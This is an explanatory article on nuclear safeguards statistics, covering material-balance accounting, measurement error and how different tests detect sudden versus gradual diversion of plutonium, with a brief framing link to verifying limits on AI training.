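# Sudden or Gradual Cheating: How the Pattern of a Violation Affects Its Detection, in Nuclear Safeguards and Covert AI Training

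## What is diversion, and how do nuclear inspectors look for it?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called nuclear safeguards to verify that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Inspectors use seals and cameras, but much of their work is bookkeeping. In each period, they compare how much material a plant should hold with how much it does hold, and look for a shortfall. A violator who wants a forbidden quantity can take it all at once or a little at a time, and statisticians have studied how that choice affects the chance of detection since about 1980. An agreement to limit the training of AI systems would raise a similar problem, with computing in place of plutonium.

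The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion, for states that have placed all their nuclear material under safeguards, as the removal of material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find that material has been diverted therefore don't also have to find a weapon. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains that international inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a plant removes material and alters its records to hide the loss. A national authority guarding against theft does not suspect the plant itself of falsifying its records.

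A diverter who falsifies the records risks an inspector remeasuring a container and finding less than the operator declared. A diverter can instead keep the records accurate and rely on the imprecision of plutonium measurements. The missing amount then appears in the plant's accounts as an ordinary discrepancy, which the diverter hopes is small enough to pass for measurement error.

### The material balance

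In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, an inspector can count. In a plant that handles liquids and powders there is nothing to count, so the operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock, and at the end of each accounting period draws up a material balance:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant begins the month with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. It should then hold 55 kg. The operator measures the closing stock and finds 53 kg, so MUF is 50 + 200 − 195 − 53 = 2 kg.

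Those 2 kg may never have existed. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the manual for a US program that analyses material balances, explains that an honest plant's balance would be exactly zero if measurements were perfect, but never is in practice. Each of the four terms carries an error, and the errors do not cancel. Some plutonium also stays in pipes and filters after a shutdown. Operators mostly estimate this "hold-up" from models, and according to the IAEA, these estimates have larger errors than ordinary accounting measurements. MUF can just as well be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

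The harm a measurement error does depends on whether it repeats. A thermometer that the factory marked wrongly might read one degree too high. Someone who reads it a hundred times will get slightly different values, depending on the angle of the eye and the rounding between the marks. That scatter is random error, and averaging the readings removes nearly all of it. The extra degree is systematic error. Averaging doesn't remove it, because it is in every reading, so it remains until somebody checks the thermometer against a better one.

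Sandia National Laboratories' *Error model* gives the form in which safeguards analysts commonly write this down:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error, drawn independently at each measurement, and s is the systematic error, which stays the same until the next recalibration. Systematic error adds up faster over time. Suppose the random error in the receipts is typically 1 kg a month. Over twelve months, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is 1 kg times the square root of twelve, or about 3.5 kg. If the instrument instead reads 0.5% too high, the error on monthly receipts of 200 kg is also 1 kg, but always in the same direction, so after a year the accounts include 12 kg that never arrived. In the balances, this looks the same as a theft of 1 kg a month. An instrument that reads 0.5% too low is worse for the inspector,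 because it would hide a real theft of that size.

Systematic error affects the stock terms less. If the same instrument measures the opening and closing stocks, its bias is added once and subtracted once, so it largely cancels when the stocks are of similar size. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads too high by the same amount still shows how much warmer today is than yesterday. Sandia National Laboratories subtracts a term for this cancellation when it calculates the uncertainty of a balance.

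### False alarms and detection

An inspector who sees a MUF of 2 kg has to decide whether it is within the normal scatter. Scatter is usually measured by the standard deviation, and about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA lists an expected uncertainty of 1%, based on operating experience in the 1970s. If the example plant achieves 1% of its monthly receipts, the standard deviation of its balance is 2 kg, so a MUF of 2 kg is within the normal scatter.

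The inspector turns this into a rule by picking an alarm limit. The false alarm probability is the chance that an honest plant's balance exceeds that limit. Because a balance combines many separate measurements, its error follows the bell-shaped normal distribution fairly closely. For a 5% false alarm probability, Burr and colleagues give a limit of 1.65 standard deviations, which is 3.3 kg in the example.

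The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when material is missing. A theft shifts the average measured balance by the amount stolen, and measurement error still scatters the result around that average. If somebody takes 6.6 kg, the average is 6.6 kg instead of zero, and the measured balance stays below the 3.3 kg limit only when the error is more than 1.65 standard deviations below average. That happens 5% of the time, so the detection probability is 95%. This gives a rule of thumb in safeguards that a test on one balance, with a 5% false alarm probability, detects a loss of 3.3 standard deviations with 95% probability. The detection probability is 99% for a theft of 8 kg, but only about 26% for a theft of 2 kg.

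A lower limit would catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms at honest plants, and each one has to be investigated. The IAEA therefore keeps the false alarm probability small and gives 1% as an example. Twelve monthly tests at 5% each would give an honest plant a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year, if the monthly errors were independent, so analysts normally fix the probability for the whole year. Keeping it at 5% for the year raises the limit for each month to about 2.6 standard deviations and lowers the chance of catching 8 kg taken in a single month from 99% to about 91%.

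### How much, and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement sets the aim of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but does not define the key terms. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of technical experts proposed numerical values for them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements.

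A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. The IAEA's 2022 *Glossary* sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because such material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

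Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut to about one-eighth of their current values. It estimated that a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the maker's skill. If that is right, an inspector who can detect the diversion of 8 kg, but no less, may miss one large enough for a weapon.

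The meaning of "timely" depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates this conversion time for the worst case, in which the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested the processes and has the non-nuclear parts ready. Cochran compared the figure for metal with the history of the Hiroshima bomb and found it reasonable, because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium components in nine days or less.

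The previous edition of the agency's glossary, the *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), also listed timeliness goals, or target times for detecting an abrupt diversion. These goals applied to states that the agency had not yet concluded were free of undeclared nuclear material and activities.

| Starting material | Conversion time (2022) | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
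| The same, as oxides, other compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors aim to detect diverted metal within one month, though a state could turn the metal into weapon components in less time. Cochran called this puzzling. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors had caught.

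The agency uses "detection time" as a planning figure, while the statistical study of tests uses it for the time that actually passes between the start of a diversion and the alarm. In 2001 the agency defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and in 2022 as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon. In the statistical sense, even a very large theft can have a detection time of many months if the plant closes its balance once a year, because nobody calculates the balance sooner.

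### Why inspectors now face a sequence

This system works poorly at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, and the large plants in Cochran's comparison can process about 800 tonnes of it a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. At an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation of a yearly balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. By the rule of thumb above, a thief would have to take 264 kg for a test on the yearly balance to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Cochran concluded that a state with such a plant could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already found in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to a summary in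 *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

The obvious remedies are to measure better or to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period and the error of each balance shrinks. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the standard deviation of that error must be no more than about 2.4 kg. If the error is 1% of the material handled, this limit is reached at 240 kg of plutonium, which the large plant handles in eleven days. A yearly balance is therefore not enough. The calculation understates the inspector's difficulty because it leaves out the error in measuring the stock inside the plant, which does not shrink when the period gets shorter. It also covers only material that goes missing within those eleven days.

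A full inventory traditionally meant interrupting production. Ellis, Ehinger and Plummer (1981), in *In-Process Inventory Estimation in a Reprocessing Facility for Near-Real-Time Accounting*, wrote that cost, downtime and constraints on operation limited such inventories at a plant designed to process 1,500 tonnes a year. They proposed estimating the plutonium inside the process instead, and tested this at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina. Los Alamos National Laboratory had been working on the same problem since 1976. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979), who worked there, argued in *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants* that adding frequent balances to the conventional ones might meet the IAEA's goals at medium and large plants.

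The result is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator continually updates detailed records of stocks and flows and shares them with the inspectors, who can then close a balance every few days without waiting for the annual inventory. Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983) reported in *Near Real Time Material Accountancy* that most of the plutonium in process sits in buffer tanks, where operators can measure it. The plutonium inside the solvent extraction equipment, where the chemical separation takes place, did not seem open to direct measurement, and they warned that it could make the method less sensitive. Some plants closed balances more often. Clark (1987), in *Overview of an Automated, Near Realtime Materials Accounting System*, described a system at the Savannah River Plant in the United States that covered 18 separate process areas and closed most of their balances at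 least once every 24 hours. The IAEA has used near-real-time accountancy in reprocessing plants since late 1990, according to *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*.

Inspectors who used to get one number a year now get a sequence of them, and a violator can choose how to spread a theft across them. The IAEA, which sets separate goals for quantity and timeliness, distinguishes between abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes a significant quantity at once, though a smaller amount may also count if it is a large fraction of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two physical inventories. When analysts divide that period into many short balances, they usually call a loss abrupt if it all falls in one or a few of them,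 and protracted if it is spread thinly over many.

If the large plant above drew up a balance every week, the scatter of each one would be about 1.5 kg by the same rough estimate. A violator who wants 8 kg within the year can take it all in one week, which is more than five times the scatter, or spread it over 52 weeks at 154 grams a week, which is about a tenth of the scatter each time. The inspector has to choose a test without knowing which pattern the violator will use.

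## Why does a test that catches a sudden loss miss a slow one, and the reverse?

An inspector who tests each balance separately misses a slow theft because the amount taken in each period is too small to stand out from that period's error. Adding up the balances combines these amounts into one total, but it also combines the errors from every period. Those errors can hide a sudden theft that would have been plain in a single balance.

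Suppose the measurement errors of the twelve balances are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit, which is 2 kg in the example plant above. A thief wants 6 units (12 kg) over the year and can take it all in one month or take 0.5 units every month. The inspector accepts a 5% probability of a false alarm over the whole year.

### Testing each balance separately

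The single-balance test raises an alarm if any month's balance exceeds a fixed limit. An honest plant avoids an alarm only if all twelve balances stay below it. If a is the false alarm probability in one month, the inspector needs

(1 − a)¹² = 0.95, so 1 − a = 0.95^(1/12) = 0.9957

A normally distributed error stays below 2.63 standard deviations with this probability, so that is the limit. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses the same root to set limits for any number of independent periods.

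Suppose the thief takes all 6 units in March. The March balance now averages 6, and it stays below the limit only if its error is lower than 2.63 − 6 = −3.37. That happens about four times in ten thousand, so the detection probability is above 0.999.

If the thief takes 0.5 a month instead, each balance averages 0.5 and exceeds the limit only if its error is above 2.13, which has a 1.7% chance of happening in any one month. The probability that all twelve tests miss the theft is 0.983¹² = 0.82, so the detection probability is about 0.18. If nothing were stolen, the chance of at least one false alarm in the twelve tests would be 5%.

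### Testing the running total

The cumulative test uses the sum of the balances:

CUMUF = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUF₁₂

The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add up, so the variance of the sum is 12 and its standard deviation is √12 = 3.46. The inspector tests only once, at the end of the year, so the 5% limit is 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.645 × 3.46 = 5.70.

The theft shifts the sum by 6 whether it happens in one month or over twelve. The sum then exceeds the limit unless its error is below 5.70 − 6 = −0.30, which is 0.09 standard deviations below average, so the detection probability is 0.53 for both patterns.

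Adding up the monthly balances helps detect the slow theft because the stolen amount grows twelvefold, from 0.5 to 6, while the scatter grows only 3.5-fold. It makes the sudden theft harder to detect, because eleven of the twelve months contain no theft and add only error. A loss that stood six standard deviations above zero in the March balance stands only 1.7 above zero in the annual sum.

The inspector also has to wait until December. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a version of the test in which the inspector checks the running total after every period and stops at the first alarm. With twelve checks instead of one, the limits have to be higher, but an alarm can come earlier, and the running total at that point estimates how much is missing.

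### Page's test

A running total that began in January still contains January's errors in December. If the first months happened to come out low, a later theft has to make up that deficit before the total rises above zero. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a sum in 1954 that discards such deficits. In each period the inspector adds the new balance, subtracts a fixed reference value k, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

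Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₙ is the balance for period n, measured in standard deviations. An alarm follows when Sₙ exceeds a limit h.

Suppose k = 0.25 and the first six monthly balances are 0.9, −1.2, 0.6, 1.1, −0.2 and 1.4. The first month brings the sum to 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The second would bring it to 0.65 − 1.2 − 0.25 = −0.80, so the inspector sets it to zero, which keeps the negative sum from carrying into later months. The next four months bring it to 0.35, 1.20, 0.75 and 1.90.

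The choice of k determines which thefts make the sum grow. When nothing is stolen, the balances average zero, so subtracting k pulls the sum down towards zero each month. A steady theft of 0.5 a month makes the average monthly change in the sum 0.5 − k. With k = 0.25, the sum tends to rise by 0.25 a month, but with k = 3 it tends to fall by 2.5 a month, so the theft hardly shows in the sum.

With a small k, the sum also retains more of the ordinary error, so the test needs a higher limit. For k = 0.25 and a yearly false alarm probability of 5%, the limit is about h = 4.7 by a standard approximation. The probability of detection is then about 0.45 for the steady theft and above 0.9 for the sudden one. Under these ideal conditions, the test is a good compromise between the first two, though it is less likely than the cumulative test to detect the steady theft and less likely than the single-balance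 test to detect the sudden one.

With k = 3, errors rarely accumulate. Even with h = 0, where any balance above 3 sets off an alarm, the yearly false alarm probability is only 1.6%. The detection probability is 0.999 for the sudden theft and 0.07 for the steady one. If the inspector lowers k to 2.63 and keeps h at 0, Page's test becomes identical to the single-balance test.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* gives the usual advice: a small k for protracted losses, a large k for abrupt ones, and as a rule of thumb half the loss per balance that the inspector wants to detect. The reason for the half is that a balance of exactly half the expected loss is equally probable with and without a theft. For an expected loss of d per period, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

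d × (x − d/2)

A balance above d/2 counts as evidence of theft, and a balance below it counts as evidence of honesty. Page's test with k = d/2 therefore adds up the evidence and starts again whenever the total favours honesty.

For any chosen k, the inspector can find the h that gives the permitted false alarm probability. *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990) plots curves of such pairs for part of the fast reactor reprocessing plant at Dounreay in Scotland. Sandia National Laboratories' program uses k = 0.5 by default, a value that suits a loss of one standard deviation per balance. In the twelve-month example, that loss is twice the monthly amount taken in the steady theft and a sixth of the amount taken in the sudden one.

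### The best test against a known pattern

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result of statistics, gives the best test for an inspector who knows exactly what the thief would do. The inspector divides the probability of the observed balances if the theft took place by their probability if it did not, and raises an alarm when this ratio is large. No other test with the same false alarm probability has a higher detection probability.

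Suppose the thief would take m₁ in the first month, m₂ in the second, and so on. With independent errors of standard deviation 1, the ratio for month i is

exp(mᵢxᵢ − mᵢ²/2)

Multiplying the twelve ratios adds their exponents. The terms mᵢ²/2 do not depend on the measurements, so the inspector can absorb them into the limit. What remains is a weighted sum of the balances:

T = m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₁₂x₁₂

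Each balance gets a weight proportional to the amount the thief would take in that month. The detection probability is

Φ(√(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₂²) − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal error is less than z standard deviations above average. For correlated errors, Avenhaus and colleagues give the corresponding formula, in which the weights also depend on how the errors of different periods move together.

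For the steady theft, all the weights are equal, so the cumulative test is the best test. The square root is √(12 × 0.25) = 1.73, and the detection probability is Φ(0.09) = 0.53. No other test of the twelve balances with a 5% false alarm probability can do better against this theft.

The best test for a theft of 6 units in March uses only the March balance and raises an alarm if it exceeds 1.645. This test will almost certainly detect that theft, but it has only a 13% chance of detecting the steady theft. If the thief acts in April instead, the chance of detection is 5%, the same as the false alarm probability. An inspector who does not know the month can use the single-balance test, which covers all twelve months but needs a higher limit, 2.63 instead of 1.645.

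No test can be best against every pattern, because the best test against one of these thefts weights all months equally and the best test against the other gives weight to March alone. The same conflict appears between thefts that differ less. The table shows the detection probability when the thief divides the 6 units equally among a given number of months. The last column assumes that the inspector knows which months those are.

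| Months with theft | Amount per month | Single-balance test | Cumulative test | Best test for the known pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.999 | 0.53 | above 0.999 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The single-balance test is better if the theft lasts up to three months, and the cumulative test is better if it lasts four months or more. For a six-month theft, both do far worse than an inspector who knew the pattern could. The last column also falls, because spreading a theft would make it harder to detect even if the inspector knew the thief's schedule. The square root in the formula shrinks from 6 to 1.73.

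The lemma concerns only the probability of an alarm by the end of the year. Avenhaus and colleagues stress that it does not account for detection time, so even the best test by this measure may give its alarm too late.

### In what sense Page's test is optimal

Statisticians also call Page's test optimal, but in a different sense from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, so the two claims do not conflict. Gary Lorden of the California Institute of Technology published the optimality result in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains it. Lorden considered a sequence of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown moment and asked how to detect the change quickly.

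Lorden fixed the average time until a false alarm and looked for the test with the shortest average delay in the worst case. He took the worst case over every possible moment of change and every possible run of measurements before it. For example, Page's sum may be at zero when the theft begins, so no earlier excess helps it reach the limit. Lorden proved that as false alarms become rarer, the ratio of the worst-case delay of Page's test to the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 1. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that Page's test achieves the shortest worst-case delay exactly, for any average time to a false alarm the inspector chooses.

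Both proofs assume that the measurements are independent and that the inspector knows their distribution before and after the change. In the example, the inspector would have to know that the thief takes 0.5 a month in order to set k at 0.25. If the thief takes only 0.25 a month, subtracting k cancels the theft on average, and the sum has no upward drift.

Lorden's result also requires the change to be permanent. A steady theft meets this condition as long as it continues. A thief who takes 6 units in March and then stops shifts only the March balance, and the April balance again averages zero, so the result does not apply to a theft confined to one period. The word "abrupt" can mislead here. Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, call a change abrupt if it happens quickly, however small it is. The start of a steady theft of 0.5 units a month is an abrupt change in their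 sense, but in safeguards the same theft is a protracted diversion.

Even the shortest possible delay can be long. Suppose the inspector sets Page's test to give one false alarm every 240 months on average. With k = 0.25, the test then takes an average of about 20 months to detect a steady theft of 0.5 a month, by the same kind of approximation as before, while the thief in the example would have finished after 12 months.

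Lorden also studied changes of unknown size. The inspector can calculate the evidence for every combination of starting time and size above some minimum, and raise an alarm when the largest value passes a limit. As false alarms become very rare, the ratio of this procedure's delay to that of a test designed for the true size approaches one. An inspector with twelve balances and a 5% false alarm probability is far from that situation, so not knowing the size still makes the test less effective.

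Avenhaus and colleagues object on more practical grounds that the theory assumes an unlimited sequence of periods, in which a test such as Page's will eventually give a false alarm even when the plant's operator is honest. A safeguards authority has to declare at regular intervals that nothing is missing, so they compared tests by the total probability of a false alarm over a fixed time.

### Systematic error in long sums

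So far the errors have been independent from month to month. Systematic errors are not, because they repeat until the next recalibration. For a sum of n balances with random error of standard deviation σᵣ and systematic error of standard deviation σₛ per period,

variance of the sum = n × σᵣ² + n² × σₛ²

The random part grows only in proportion to n. The sum contains the same systematic error n times, which multiplies its variance by n².

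Suppose the monthly standard deviation in the example is still 1, but a quarter of the variance is systematic (σᵣ² = 0.75 and σₛ² = 0.25). The variance of the annual sum is then 12 × 0.75 + 144 × 0.25 = 9 + 36 = 45, so the standard deviation rises from 3.46 to 6.7. The alarm limit rises from 5.7 to 11.0, and the cumulative test's detection probability falls from 0.53 to 0.23. The single-balance test still detects 6 units taken in one month with a probability above 0.999, because the standard deviation of each monthly balance is unchanged.

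Waiting longer hardly helps. If the thief continues to take 0.5 a month, the missing amount grows in proportion to the number of months, but so does the systematic part of the error. However many years the inspector adds up, the total stolen never exceeds one standard deviation of the sum, and the detection probability never rises above about 0.26. If the errors were purely random, the detection probability would approach 1.

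The systematic part can be much larger in a real plant. Avenhaus and colleagues modelled a reprocessing plant that handles about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. The plant receives 15 batches of 16.73 kg in each period, and the measurement of each batch has a random error and a systematic error of 1% (0.167 kg) each. The table shows how the two errors grow when the inspector adds up all the input measurements.

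| Input measurements | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 0.17 kg | 0.17 kg |
| 15 batches (one period) | 0.65 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 900 batches (60 periods) | 5.0 kg | 151 kg |

With all other errors included, the standard deviation is 4.0 kg for one balance and 154 kg for the sum of 60. As a rule of thumb, a test detects a loss of 3.3 standard deviations with 95% probability. A test on one balance can therefore detect a loss of 13 kg with that probability, while a test on the sum needs a loss of about 510 kg, more than 60 significant quantities. If the operator recalibrated every instrument after each period, the standard deviation of the sum would be only 20.8 kg, and the detectable loss would fall to about 69 kg. Frequent recalibration therefore improves detection of a slow theft far more than a better choice of test could.

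Errors in measuring the stock, by contrast, mostly cancel when the monthly balances are added up. The closing stock for March is also the opening stock for April. If the operator measures it 1 kg too low, the March balance comes out 1 kg too high and the April balance 1 kg too low, so the two errors cancel in the sum. Over a year, only the errors in the first and last stock measurements remain. An error in a shared stock measurement therefore pushes neighbouring balances in opposite directions, while a shared calibration error pushes them in the same direction.

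### Subtracting a prediction

These links mean that earlier balances contain information about the error in the next one, and an inspector can use it. A MUF residual is the part of a balance that the earlier balances did not predict:

residual = MUF − value predicted from the earlier MUFs

For two balances with equal scatter and correlation ρ, the second residual is MUF₂ − ρ × MUF₁. The residuals scatter less than the original balances, and they are independent of each other, so the inspector can set limits with the simple root formula above. Page's test also needs independent values to work as intended, so analysts usually divide each residual by its standard deviation and apply the test to the results.

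K. B. Stewart arrived at the same calculation in 1958, as Avenhaus and colleagues recount, by asking which figure an inspector should use as the opening stock for a new period. Stewart took a weighted average of two estimates, the measured stock and the book stock (the amount that should be there according to the records), and gave more weight to the more precise one. If the book stock has some weight, a theft that escaped notice in March raises the opening figure for April, because the books still include the stolen material. Part of the March theft then appears in the April residual, and the inspector gets a second chance to detect it.

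Systematic error has the opposite effect. If the balances have been high for several months, an instrument is probably reading wrongly, so the inspector predicts a high balance for the next month too and subtracts that prediction from the actual balance. A steady theft that begins in the first month also raises every balance by the same amount. The calculation cannot distinguish it from a calibration error, so it subtracts most of the theft as well.

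The twelve-month example shows how fast this happens. When a quarter of the variance is systematic, the best prediction after n months is the average of the earlier balances multiplied by n/(n + 3). A theft of 0.5 a month therefore leaves an average residual of

0.5 × 3/(n + 3)

The residual averages 0.5 in the first month, 0.375 in the second and 0.11 in the twelfth. A single-balance test on the residuals detects this theft with a probability of about 0.10, only twice the false alarm probability.

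A theft that begins later is easier to detect, because the inspector can compare it with months when nothing was taken. If the thief takes nothing for six months and then 1 unit a month for the other six, the residual averages 1 in the seventh month and is still 0.64 in the twelfth. A sudden theft of 6 units in December is also easier to detect in the residuals than in the original balances. The prediction removes part of the error and reduces the scatter from 1 to 0.90, so the theft stands 6.7 standard deviations above zero instead of 6.

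A test can also detect a slow theft when the theft stops. If the thief takes 0.75 a month for eight months and then stops, the prediction for the ninth month still includes 8/11 of the monthly loss. The balance returns to an average of zero, so the residual averages −0.55. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore set limits on the residuals both above and below zero when they compared tests over many periods. In their simulations, a loss that lasted for the first 40 of 60 periods went largely undetected until it stopped.

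The residuals keep all the information in the original data. An inspector who knew that the theft was steady could weight each residual as the Neyman-Pearson lemma prescribes and match the cumulative test's 0.23 exactly. The weakness comes from testing the residuals one by one, or from adding them with weights that suit a different pattern.

To calculate a residual, the inspector must also know how much of the error is random and how much is systematic, because the prediction depends on it. Adding up the balances doesn't require this knowledge, and the inspector needs the size of the errors only to set the limit. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well tests on residuals would work if the figures for random and systematic error were wrong.

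## Has any test proved best against both patterns?

No test has proved best against both patterns. Since about 1980, analysts have compared the tests on simulated accounts by choosing what the thief takes and when, then counting how often each test raises an alarm. The ranking of the tests changed with the loss pattern, and sometimes with the size of the measurement errors.

### Sixty balances at a model plant

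Avenhaus and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons. They used the model plant already described, which reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. They followed it through 60 five-day balances, or a year and a half of operation, and assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments. Every test had a 5% probability of a false alarm over the 60 periods, so no test had an advantage from raising more false alarms.

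The cumulative test, checked after every period, and a version of Page's test with k = 0 both used the raw balances. Three other tests used the MUF residuals. The first set a limit on each residual separately, and the second applied Page's test to them. The third, called a power-one test, added them up and compared the sum with a limit that rises over time. With independent measurements, a power-one test is certain to detect a constant loss eventually, yet its total false alarm probability stays below a fixed value however long the inspector continues. The Neyman-Pearson test, the best possible test for an inspector who knows the pattern, served as a benchmark.

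The thief took 30, 40 or 50 kg in one of three patterns: in 40 consecutive periods, in two blocks of six periods each, or in every fifth period, eight times in all. Each pattern had three possible starting dates. The study also included a loss spread evenly over all 60 periods, totalling 50 kg or 500 kg. The table shows detection probabilities in percent, with a range where the starting date affected the result.

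| Test | 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 50 kg over 40 consecutive periods | 50 kg over all 60 periods | 500 kg over all 60 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test for the known pattern | 99.9 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 94.5 |
| Cumulative test, raw balances | 5.9–9.4 | 6.0–11.7 | 8.5 | 90.3 |
| Page's test, raw balances | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 94.4 |
| Each residual separately | 99.6–99.9 | 24.5–39.0 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
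| Page's test, residuals | 99.9 | 95.7–99.9 | 5.3 | 26.4 |
| Power-one test, residuals | 97.9–99.5 | 79.2–99.4 | 5.2 | 49.6 |

For the two blocks, the tests on residuals come close to the best possible result, and the tests on raw balances do little better than the 5% false alarm probability. When the thief takes 500 kg evenly over all 60 periods, the tests on raw balances do better than those on residuals. The two columns differ in the total as well as in the pattern, because even the best test for an evenly spread loss of 50 kg detects it only 9.3% of the time.

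A loss of 500 kg spread evenly over the periods is 8.3 kg in each, slightly more than one significant quantity every five working days for a year and a half. Yet the test that examines each residual separately misses this loss 78% of the time.

Calibration errors cause both results. Without recalibration, the standard deviation of the sum of all 60 balances is 154 kg, so a loss of 50 kg shifts the sum by only about a third of a standard deviation. The cumulative test performs almost the same however the thief divides the 50 kg.

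The tests on residuals subtract most of the calibration error. In this plant the error is typically about 2.6 kg per period, and averaging nine balances without theft estimates it to within about 0.4 kg. If the thief then begins to take 4.2 kg per period, as in the two blocks, the rise stands out. An even loss from the first period leaves no balances without theft, so the calculation subtracts most of the theft too.

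Recalibrating after each period would cut the 154 kg to about 21 kg. A single test on the total would then detect a 50 kg loss spread evenly over the periods with a probability of about 78% instead of 9%.

### Slow thefts with a beginning or an end

Tests on the residuals detect some slow thefts reliably but fail on others. A thief who spreads 50 kg over 40 periods takes 1.25 kg at a time, less than a third of the standard deviation of one balance. This is a protracted diversion, yet Page's test on the residuals detects it at least 95.7% of the time. It detects the thefts in every fifth period at least 94.5% of the time. These tests fail when the theft fills every period and leaves no honest ones for comparison.

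Avenhaus and colleagues distinguished between a constant loss in every period and a loss in only some periods. They concluded that no "optimum test procedure" covers every loss pattern, and suggested using two tests together, one for each kind of loss.

The more familiar contrast appears when the inspector tests the residuals one at a time. This test detects the two blocks at least 99.6% of the time, but the 40-period theft only 25% to 39% of the time. Page's test adds up the small excesses, so it detects most of what testing them one at a time misses.

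The starting date matters more with smaller thefts. When 30 kg is stolen over 40 periods, Page's test on the residuals detects the theft 76% of the time if it begins in the first period, 55% if it begins in the eleventh and 89% if it begins in the twenty-first. A thief who begins in the eleventh period leaves ten honest periods before the theft and ten after it. Beginning in the first or twenty-first period leaves twenty honest periods in a row, which gives the inspector a better basis for comparison.

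The order of the tests can change with only two balances. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated this case for a loss of 19.9 kg:

| Loss pattern | Cumulative test | Each residual separately |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each period | 93.6% | 88% |
| Everything in the second period | 92.6% | 99.9% |

The cumulative test gives nearly the same result for both patterns. The test on residuals does worse against the even split and better against the single theft.

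All these probabilities count any alarm up to the end of the sequence, however late. For the two blocks of theft, with a total of 50 kg, the tests on residuals raised the alarm on average two to five periods after the theft began. For a theft that ran from the first period to the fortieth, Page's test on the residuals raised the alarm on average in about the fiftieth period, after the theft had ended and nearly 250 working days after it began. Even a detection probability of 99.8% therefore doesn't mean that an inspector will be alerted in time to intervene before the material is gone.

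*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* treats this as a general conflict in which an inspector cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. It compares average detection times for a protracted loss and discusses how to choose a "best" test, but does not recommend one.

### The test that won an earlier comparison

A test can look best against every pattern if the comparison leaves out the one it handles badly. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a comparison of eleven versions of eight basic tests, carried out between December 1980 and July 1982. The simulated thief took about 30 or 50 kg in equal amounts over five or ten consecutive periods, beginning in the first, eleventh or twenty-first period. The analysts ran each combination with small and with large errors in measuring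 material flows, which made 24 cases. They added two cases without theft to check for false alarms.

The power-one test on residuals did best overall. Its detection probability was at least 87% in all 24 cases, and it was never more than five percentage points behind the best test. When the flow errors were large, a single cumulative test at the end of 35 periods detected the same thefts only 9% to 13% of the time.

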